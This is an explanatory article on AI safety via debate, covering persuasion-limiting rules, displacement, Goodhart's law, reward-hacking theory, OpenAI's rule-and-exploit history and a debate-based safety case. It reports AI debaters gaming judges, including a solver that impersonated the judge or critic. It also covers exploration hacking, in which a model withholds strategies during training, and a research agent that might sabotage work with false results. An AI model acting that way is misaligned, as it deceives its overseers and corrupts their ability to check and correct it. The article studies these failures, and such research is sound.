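# How debaters adapt when debate rules restrict persuasion

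## Debate protocols, their rules, and how persuasion could move

A debate protocol is the set of rules for a contest in which two advocates argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The rules set who speaks when, what each advocate may say, how the judge decides and what the winner gains. Courts and school debating leagues work this way. AI researchers adopted debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

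The judge in a debate usually knows less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues use the example of a person choosing a vacation to show how debate could still work. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler may not have thought of any of this but can judge each point once somebody raises it. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth.

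Judges also respond to length, confidence and emotive language, and many protocols include rules to limit their influence. A debater who gains by winning then has a motive to look for other ways to sway the judge that the rules still allow. It is an open question whether such rules remove the advantage gained from persuasive tactics or only shift it to different ones. The question is hardest to answer in moral disputes, where there is no answer key to check the judge's decisions against.

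### Debate for a verdict and debate for training

In the simpler use of debate, somebody who needs an answer follows the debate and then decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this use in experiments with 507 people. The judges said which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly did not improve. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

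The other use of debate is to train the advocates. A training program turns each verdict into a reward and adjusts the AI system to make the kinds of statement that won more likely. Once training ends, the system can answer questions without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The same model played a solver, who proposed an answer, and a critic, who attacked it. The judge, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

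The difference matters for persuasion. In a one-off debate an advocate brings whatever habits of argument it already has. Training changes the habits themselves, toward whatever this particular judge rewards, and a rule that works in the first setting may fail in the second. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for a technique in which several AI models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separate that from debate before a judge.)

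### What the rules are for

Limits on length are the most common restriction. When Kenton and colleagues ran early trials without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew much longer and it won almost every exchange, because the judge tended to favor longer text. The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and the problem stopped. However, a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error. Carro and colleagues capped turns at 100 words to hold the attention of human readers.

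Rules on tone are meant to reduce the influence of emotion and polish on the debate. Some concern the judge's behavior more than the debater's. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells debaters that the judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. The judge may still be influenced by them, and debaters may not follow an instruction that carries no penalty. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to act as an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. They still rewarded it for winning, and by the end of training it nitpicked just as much as a critic told to attack.

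Other rules control how arguments are structured. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes detailed rules from work at OpenAI in late 2019. Each argument had to consist of two to four claims and fit within 250 characters. This gave the opponent specific claims to attack, whereas in free-form debates a dishonest advocate could dodge questions and keep repeating the most attractive part of the case. The opponent could then raise objections, and the advocate either conceded or challenged each one. One challenged objection became the whole subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate. This narrowing, called recursion, means the judge doesn't have to weigh an argument too large to follow. It should also let an honest advocate steer the debate to the exact flaw in the other side's case.

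The same rulebook allowed cross-examination, in which an advocate questions an earlier copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. This is possible with AI systems because a saved copy can answer without knowing how the debate continued. The rule is meant to catch advocates who defend a claim in one sense and draw a conclusion from it in another. Under questioning, they must either commit to one sense or give inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge.

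Protocols may also contain rules on consistency, the duty to reply and the order of speaking. Order can matter a good deal. In an experiment with detective stories, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues had both advocates write at the same time and then swapped the order in which their arguments appeared.

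### Rhetorical advantage and displacement

Rhetorical advantage is how far an advocate can change verdicts through presentation and selection while the evidence and the merits stay the same. The definition holds evidence and merits fixed because a judge should be open to persuasion. A debate has worked if the judge changes sides because an advocate raised a relevant fact that nobody had considered.

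The main experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to measuring the advantage directly. They generated debates about four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches using jargon, fallacies, extra length or the early placement of a favorable point, without changing the facts of the story. They applied the rewriting equally to speeches accusing the culprit and speeches accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 people, each judging a single debate, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so they differed from the originals in more than style.

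That method depends on stories with known culprits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, worked out a measure for questions without an agreed answer. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split, had four AI models write arguments for both sides, and assigned the models to sides at random. If AI judges responded only to the merits of a case, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n debates, the departure from an even split is

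|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

which gives 0 for equal success and 0.25 when one advocate wins three quarters of the debates. Across 20 configurations of AI judge, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time.

Some of that gap may reflect better legal points rather than better rhetoric. To test this, Suttle and Lillis repeated the exercise after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments the lawyers made in the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing for lack of good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. But for most judges, the average gap changed by at most about 0.03 on the scale above. This suggests that presentation accounts for much of the gap, though the stronger advocates may also have made better use of the summary.

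Displacement is an increase in an advocate's use of permitted means of persuasion after a rule bans another. Suppose emotive language gives an advocate an advantage of eight percentage points, and a rule bans it. The advocate turns to carefully chosen examples and gains three points from them. Despite this displacement, the rule has cut the advantage by five points. If the examples had added eight points, the rule would have changed the advocate's method but not the advantage. Assessing a rule therefore requires comparing verdicts before and after it, as well as counting how often advocates use a tactic.

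Few studies have done both. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic with a 150-word limit began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game. This shows that a length rule leaves room for emphasis, but not that the rule caused the critic to replace length with emphasis. The 150-word limit was the loosest of the three, and the team does not report how much emphasis the critic used when there was no limit.

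### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general reason to expect displacement. In its familiar form, a measure that is made a target tends to stop being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In a debate, the measure is the judge's verdict, but people want the better-supported answer.

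*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in AI training, reports that higher scores typically go with higher quality at first. Later, the system reaches unusual outputs for which the scoring no longer tracks quality and superficial features determine the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how the average true quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If extreme scoring errors are rare compared with extreme differences in quality, pushing for higher scores remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. On this account, a debate rule could help by ruling out the kinds of statement that produce a judge's largest errors.

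Training can lead a debater to get around a rule without anyone intending it. The system produces many variations, and those the judge rewards become more frequent. When a rule stops one tactic from being rewarded, the most rewarded of the remaining tactics becomes more common. Random errors by the judge do little harm because they tend to cancel out over many debates, but an error that always goes the same way reliably produces reward. Winning through such errors is called judge hacking. Irving notes that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic single out systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

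The tactics can be hard to foresee. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without any critic, it learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its answers did this when training was 30% complete. A list of banned emotive words would not have caught it. The team thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players, so rules are necessary, but it is unclear how many are enough.

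### The kidney case

Take the question "Should people be allowed to sell a kidney?" One advocate argues yes and the other no, under four rules:

1. Both advocates must use neutral wording.
2. Each argument consists of two to four sub-claims, which together should settle the claim they support.
3. The debate pursues one objection per round, and the next round is about that objection alone.
4. The judge rules only on the last sub-claim, and this ruling decides the whole debate.

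The last three follow the OpenAI rulebook closely. A debate that starts with the legality of kidney sales might end three rounds later with the judge deciding whether sellers understand the risks of surgery, and the advocate who wins that point also wins the original question.

OpenAI's debaters argued about physics puzzles with a correct answer. The kidney case mixes facts that someone could look up with judgments about exploitation, bodily freedom and the claims of patients who need a transplant. Existing work on debate training mostly avoids such questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate could make an AI system safe, but they exclude questions that involve value judgments from that argument. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning in subjective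 matters than in mathematics.

An advocate who obeys all four rules still has choices to make. When decomposing the question, the advocate chooses which sub-claims will stand in for it. The advocate also chooses which objection to press and how to word each fact, since several descriptions of the same fact may all pass as neutral. Even with an even tone, the advocate can still select which true facts, examples and comparisons to mention.

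### Four views

One view is that rules only redirect persuasion, because an advocate who wants to win shifts effort to whatever the rules still allow and recovers most of the lost advantage. A second is that the right rules make honest argument win, because they let an honest opponent expose a misleading move and turn it into a losing one. A third is that rules reduce the advantage gained from persuasion even if some of it shifts to other tactics, since those tactics are often weaker than the forbidden ones. A fourth is that moral argument cannot be separated from rhetoric, because deciding how to describe a kidney sale, for example, is already part of deciding whether it is wrong.

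The views differ on the choices that the four rules leave to the advocate. They differ on who should decide how a moral question is broken up, and on whether cross-examination can settle the meaning of a word like "exploitation" as it might settle the meaning of a term in physics. They also differ on whether competition leads advocates to press the most important objection or the one that is hardest to answer in the space allowed, and on whether a neutral tone weakens persuasion or makes it harder to notice.

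## The view that rules only move persuasion

People who hold this view argue that a rule changes what an advocate may say, but the advocate's reward still depends on the verdict. An advocate who loses one way of swaying the judge therefore has as much reason as before to find another. The rule also leaves the judge unchanged, and a judge who gives too much weight to a vivid phrase will probably give too much weight to a vivid example.

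In the kidney debate, the advocate against sales might want to write that the rich are harvesting organs from the poor. The rule on neutral wording forbids that, so the advocate reports the share of sellers who were in debt. The advocate for sales replaces phrases about leaving patients to die with the number of people who died last year while waiting for a kidney. Both figures may be true and relevant, and both push the judge the same way as the phrases they replaced. If the rules then require figures that cover all sellers and all patients, each advocate can still choose which figures to give, such as sellers' debts instead of their health ten years later.

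A ban covers only the tactics its writers anticipated. Rules that prescribe a form, such as two to four sub-claims per argument, still let the advocate choose the content. If the view is right, the list of rules will grow and the tactics will change, but the better persuader will keep about the same advantage in verdicts.

### Rule, exploit and new rule at OpenAI

The OpenAI work behind the rulebook in the kidney case documents this pattern in detail. Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 writing debate rules, watching people exploit them and rewriting them. The debaters were people standing in for capable AI systems. One defended the correct answer to a question and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was free to mislead.

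The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful understanding but little calculation. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. Several promising ones proved unsuitable when the team tried arguing for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it. Moral questions usually have a reasonable case on both sides, so the experiments did not cover the kind of dispute where the view matters most.

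The first debates had few rules. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with how often judges were right before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which could be correct or incorrect. The team dropped this plan, partly because crowd workers tended to rush. Debates with more careful judges, who could question the debaters, still didn't work reliably, even when the judges were very capable and spent about an hour on them.

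Much of the trouble came from evasion. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand what varying density meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges struggled to track which questions the debaters had answered.

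The team responded by setting a tougher standard: judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and both the debaters and the experimenters should feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. The team also tightened the structure of the debates by requiring debaters to state separate claims and pursuing one of them in each round. Explaining this structure on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes compared an argument to a tree of questions and sub-questions, where following a single path down to something a person can check reveals something about the whole tree.

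Recursion made evasion harder, but it made ambiguity matter more, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things. Dishonest debaters also gained by breaking the problem down misleadingly before the other side had offered an approach. To counter this, the team had both sides write at the same time, with each presenting its own case and attacking the other's.

Cross-examination was meant to counter ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues report that it "seems to help in practice", but they could not test it in its intended form because it requires a saved copy of the debater, which is impossible with people. One substitute was to rewind the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which relied on good faith. Another, which the team had not yet tried, was to question a teammate who had left the room before the debate began.

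The next exploit relied on a rule that the judge should treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with an argument so long or confusing that neither side could find the mistake. The team kept adding rules in 2020. One version chose at random which debater would pick the next sub-claim, but a dishonest debater could use those turns to keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. The team began deducting a small part of a debater's score for each pick. By the end of that year, it still had no fix for arguments that were too long or confusing to check.

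Barnes and colleagues give 90% as a target but report no rate of correct verdicts under any version of the rules. Their evidence is the tactics they saw in debates and their impressions of whether a rule helped. This is good evidence that dishonest debaters kept finding something new to exploit, but it doesn't show whether those debaters won less often as the rules improved, which the view denies.

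The team was also looking for failures. Its procedure was to run debates until they worked reliably, then try harder to break them with more difficult questions or outside attackers. Barnes appealed for such attackers in August 2020 and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. This kind of research adds to the list of exploits whether or not the rules are improving. The later exploits do look harder to carry out than the early ones, since anyone can pretend not to understand a question, but it takes planning to construct an argument that defeats an equally informed opponent. However, the team concluded in 2020 that it could probably construct such an argument for every physics question it was studying.

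### Why some room is always left

Three theoretical works suggest that careless rule-writing did not cause the trouble at OpenAI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who can measure only part of what a worker does. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores. Teachers may respond by spending more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or writing, which the test does not measure.

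Their clearest result concerns a building contractor who divides attention between care, t₁, which the customer cannot measure, and finishing on time, t₂, which the customer can. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- The contractor's effort costs depend only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so attention moves freely between the two tasks.
- The job is worth nothing to the customer without some care, however quickly the contractor finishes.
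- The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

Suppose the contract pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured timeliness. If α is positive, an hour spent on timeliness earns money and an hour spent on care earns none, so the contractor spends all their time on timeliness and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the customer asks. The customer therefore does best to pay no bonus, even though timeliness is valuable and measurable.

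A debate rewards an advocate for winning the verdict, so helping the judge understand the question earns a reward only if it also wins votes. When a rule bans emotive language, the advocate turns to whatever now wins the most votes, which may or may not be honest explanation. The comparison depends on winning votes and informing the judge competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if working on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. An advocate who studies the risks of kidney surgery in order to win may also become better able to inform the judge.

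Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a system can safely pursue a stand-in for what people want. Let J₁ be the true value of a way of behaving and J₂ its score on the stand-in. In a debate, J₁ could be how well the advocate informs the judge and J₂ the expected number of votes. The stand-in is hackable if the system has two possible ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

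J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π′ to π raises the score but makes the outcome worse. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If it earns one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, it scores more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable.

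Skalse and colleagues prove that the second case is the normal one for a system that can vary the probability of each choice it makes. Its only unhackable stand-ins are those that rank all ways of behaving exactly as the true value does and those that give everything the same score. This holds even when only behavior that scores close to the maximum is considered. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A language model chooses its words by probability, so the result is relevant to trained debaters. A word limit makes the number of possible speeches finite, but a debater can still assign probabilities to them in infinitely many ways.

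The result changes if the system must choose from a finite list of fixed ways of behaving. As long as at least two of them really differ, there is always an unhackable stand-in for the true value that is neither a copy of it nor a constant. However, a judge's verdict isn't guaranteed to be such a stand-in.

A third work, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), examines how much harm an incomplete objective can do. It models a person who cares about L features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always wants more of each feature, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually requires less of another. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the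 objective. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices the features that its objective leaves out.

They prove that the decline has no limit if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Debate involves a similar scarcity, because an advocate with 100 words must give something up to make room for a persuasive example. If typical examples win no more votes than unusual ones, the advocate can easily give up accuracy about what is typical. The claim of unlimited decline applies less well to debate, because a judge can do no worse than get every case wrong.

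### Does it follow that nothing is gained?

These results make it very likely that any practical set of debate rules leaves some way to win votes while informing the judge less well. To conclude that rules achieve nothing, we also need to assume that the remaining tactics are worth as much to the advocate as the banned ones, which none of the three works proves.

If an advocate always uses the tactic that wins most often against a particular judge and opponent, a rule that bans that tactic and changes nothing else cannot raise the advocate's win rate. The rate stays the same only if a permitted tactic is just as good, and there is no general reason why one should be.

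In practice, rules change more than where persuasion happens, sometimes for the worse. A length limit also shortens the honest side's explanation. A judge who knows the rules forbid emotive language may become less careful. At OpenAI, recursion solved one problem but made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. A rule can therefore make verdicts less accurate, but these effects are also a reason to doubt that the total advantage stays constant.

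Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which a ban works completely. An employee divides the day between the employer's work and several kinds of personal business, such as private phone calls. The employer pays for work at rate α and can forbid a personal activity altogether but cannot monitor how much of it goes on. The employee spends time on each personal activity until another minute of it is worth no more than α. If the employer bans phone calls, another minute of any other personal activity is still worth no more than a minute of paid work, so the employee moves all the time spent on calls to the job rather than to other personal activities.

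This works because the job already pays well enough to attract some of the employee's time. If it did not, the employee would spend more time on the remaining personal activities after the ban, though in this model the increase would be less than the time the ban freed. In a debate, the equivalent of pay is the number of votes an advocate can win through honest explanation. If explanation already wins many votes, a ban on emotive language should push advocates mostly toward it, but if it wins few, they will look for another trick.

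Skalse and colleagues are similarly cautious about their theorem, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and citing experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Their definition of hackability also includes some harmless cases. For example, a speech that concedes the opponent's best points may inform the judge better than an ordinary honest speech but win fewer votes. That is enough to make the verdict hackable, even if no advocate ever misleads the judge. One of the remedies they recommend is to limit what the system can do, which is the purpose of a debate rule.

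Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who keeps updating a machine's objective can gain at every step. At each update, the objective must cover the features that matter most at that point, and the machine must sacrifice other features only when doing so serves the objective. By this reasoning, OpenAI's series of rules and exploits could have been a series of improvements. But the guarantee requires the person to know what matters most at each stage, which is hard for people writing rules for a moral dispute.

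The training runs by Kenton and colleagues are more direct evidence that a restriction can help. In early runs without a limit on the critic's visible text, accuracy collapsed. With limits, debate training closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The critic still wrote emphatically under the limits, but the solver did better at mathematics than it would have without debate.

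### Stronger advocates

Supporters of the view can accept these points and argue that the gains will not last. A rule looks effective when advocates are not very good at finding other ways to persuade, and better advocates will search more thoroughly for methods the rule still allows. Kenton and colleagues similarly hypothesize that, in training generally, strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the true reward and its stand-in rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence about what happens later.

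The argument is most convincing when one permitted tactic is enough to win nearly every time. Suppose a mediocre advocate for a wrong answer wins 40% of debates with emotive language and 25% without it. Banning emotive language then lowers the advocate's win rate by 15 percentage points. A much better advocate might win 97% with it and 95% without it, because a second reliable tactic adds little when the first already wins almost every debate. The same ban lowers that advocate's win rate by only two points. This requires only that the judge have at least one serious weakness that the rules leave open, not that the total amount of persuasion stay constant.

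A more skilled debater can exploit such a weakness only if it exists, which depends on the judge and the subject. An honest opponent who improves at the same rate may also expose tricks that a weaker one would have missed, although OpenAI's oversized arguments worked even when the two debaters were equally well informed. Testing the reply would require keeping the judge and the rule the same while increasing the debaters' skill, and comparing verdicts with and without the rule at each skill level. Neither the OpenAI experiments nor the runs by Kenton and colleagues had that design.

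Speed matters as well as skill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated revision holds only if the machine changes things slowly compared with the time people need to respond. The OpenAI team could read each debate between people and rewrite the rules before the next one. But an AI system in training may go through thousands of debates before anyone reads a transcript, and by then it may have learned to rely on a tactic the rule-writers have not seen.

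## The view that the right rules make honest argument win

Supporters of this view agree that advocates will look for any loophole in the rules, but they rely on the opponent to look just as hard. In AI training, the opponent can improve as quickly as the advocate, so it may catch a new trick long before a person reads the transcript. The rules are meant to let the opponent use that trick against the advocate who tried it.

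In the kidney debate, one advocate replaced talk of harvested organs with the share of sellers who were in debt. Suppose 80% of sellers had debts, but so did 78% of their neighbors who kept both kidneys. The opponent can object that the figure is weak evidence about why people sell. The next round is only about that objection, so the advocate can't change the subject and loses the whole debate. An advocate who foresees this will leave the figure out or give both percentages.

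If every misleading move carries the same risk, an advocate who gives up one trick gains nothing by switching to another. The rule-writers also don't have to predict each trick, which a list of bans would require. However, the opponent must know the fact that a misleading argument leaves out, and the judge must see why it matters. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose judging a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is, a test that suits this view.

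### The debate game

Irving and colleagues made their debate game zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Their argument that honesty wins depends on the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. A liar has to defend every statement that the false answer depends on, while the opponent needs to refute only one. Each defense also gives the opponent new statements to attack. The claim may hold in some settings but not others, and they treat it as a question to test by experiment.

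If the claim is true, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Under this theory, honest debaters would still try to persuade, choosing clear wording and memorable examples to support true answers.

A single refuted point can decide the debate because debaters may not switch arguments. In the vacation example, the debater who proposed Alaska might respond to Bali by suggesting Hawaii. Irving and colleagues think that debater should lose, since Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. The theory is about fully trained debaters who open with their best argument, so if that argument fails, a weaker one would not have saved the answer. The same rule would be harsh in ordinary conversation, where people learn as they talk.

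The reasoning works only if the answer depends on the refuted point. A person can have several independent reasons for opposing kidney sales, and a bad statistic about debt doesn't weaken the others. An advocate at equilibrium would avoid the statistic, but a less skilled one could lose a good case because of it.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea in a game without language. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two AI debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% with it. With four, it was 48.2% and 85.2%. A rule on tone still lets debaters persuade by selecting what to show, and in this game an honest opponent could usually counter that. But a pixel has a definite value, and the debaters could not influence how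 the judge interpreted it.

### Counting primes by halves

The clearest example from Irving and colleagues is a debate about how many prime numbers a range contains. Alice states a total, and Bob tries to show that it is wrong. Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number remains. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

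There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Half Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have followed it to another false claim about a single number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could have picked any half and she would have had a true count to give. The judge only has to add small numbers and check one of them, even when the range is enormous. Forty rounds are enough for about a trillion numbers.

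Eloquence doesn't help either debater, because they can only give two counts or choose a half. To choose correctly, Bob has to know which half has a false count. That is easy for numbers up to 15, but for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### What debate can decide in theory

The halving trick works for far more than primes. A procedure is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists use as a rough definition of "efficient". PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time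 judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

The proof adds one statement at a time. Let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. Without any debate, the judge can answer only questions that H can solve directly. If Alice may offer one statement, x, she wins whenever there is some x that makes H(q, x) come out as "yes". This covers the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies the right evidence. If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs an x that makes H answer "yes" whatever y he chooses. With more turns, the condition for Alice to win becomes

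∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If this formula is true, Alice can always choose a statement that keeps it true, whatever Bob does next. If it is false, Bob can always keep it false. When both play perfectly, the verdict therefore matches the formula. A standard theorem supplies the last step: every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of statements.

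Repeatedly halving the dispute helps explain why. A computer with limited memory may run for an exponentially long time, but Alice can state its result and what its memory contained halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

The theorem assumes ideal debaters and an ideal judge:

- **Finding flaws.** Both advocates have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which part of a false argument to attack.
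- **Judging the last question.** The judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, whereas a real debate has to rely on the judgment that people or AI models already have.
- **Equilibrium.** Both advocates play as well as possible. An opponent who is only partly trained may miss a lie that a perfect one would catch.

Rules alone cannot guarantee that honest argument wins. They can make a flaw easier to attack, but the opponent still has to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) present newer protocols meant to ease this problem.

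### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game.
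2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the system.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The first claim replaces the theorem's assumption of perfect play. An AI system could undermine it by exploration hacking, avoiding strategies during training so that the training doesn't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep from people. As one test, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back. The researchers don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and they expect it to require new methods for examining the inside of a model.

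The second claim covers both flaw-finding and the judge's reliability. The debate protocol must prevent a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find, and people must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually face. Unlike the theorem, which guarantees a correct verdict every time, the safety case allows some mistakes. It therefore needs the fourth claim, which depends on the setting. The research agent works in an offline data center that the company regularly resets, so a few bad actions should do little damage.

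Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind. Evidence for parts of it is starting to appear. Kenton and colleagues found that training with an opponent reduced reward hacking in mathematics. The sketch excludes moral disputes, partly because it covers only questions on which its designers expect people to have less systematic bias.

### How little the judge has to read

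Some recent theory makes the judge's task look remarkably small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with s elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs log₂ s bits to read which step Bob chose, and three more for its two inputs and result:

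log₂ s + 3

For a calculation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better in general, because when the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

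Alice's written calculation can be enormous, but its length and emphasis cannot sway a judge who reads only one step. But if the judge gets that step wrong, the judge gets the whole question wrong. The proof assumes that the judge never makes this mistake and that both debaters are all-powerful.

People do not often judge this way on their own. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, 196 judges read a debate with one side's speeches rewritten, and only eight based their decision on inconsistencies. Two of those eight chose the rewritten side, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). Eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, and they may have been more careful readers anyway. But the fact that so few judges decided this way is a reason for a protocol to direct the judge to the disputed step.

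### When the judge makes systematic errors

Even a judge's rare mistakes can be harmful. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate toward a judge's blind spots. In the prime-counting game, suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 times 13) but is right about every other number from 0 to 127. There are 31 primes in this range, and Alice says there are 32. At each split, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Only her count for that half is false, so Bob has to pick it, and his correct choices lead the debate to 91. The judge accepts 91 as prime and Alice wins, although the judge is right about more than 99% of the numbers.

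One more round would solve this case, because Bob could show the judge the multiplication. The dangerous errors are those that remain after the opponent's best reply. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error. A judge in the kidney debate might keep giving too little weight to future patients because a seller is easier to picture, even after an advocate points this out.

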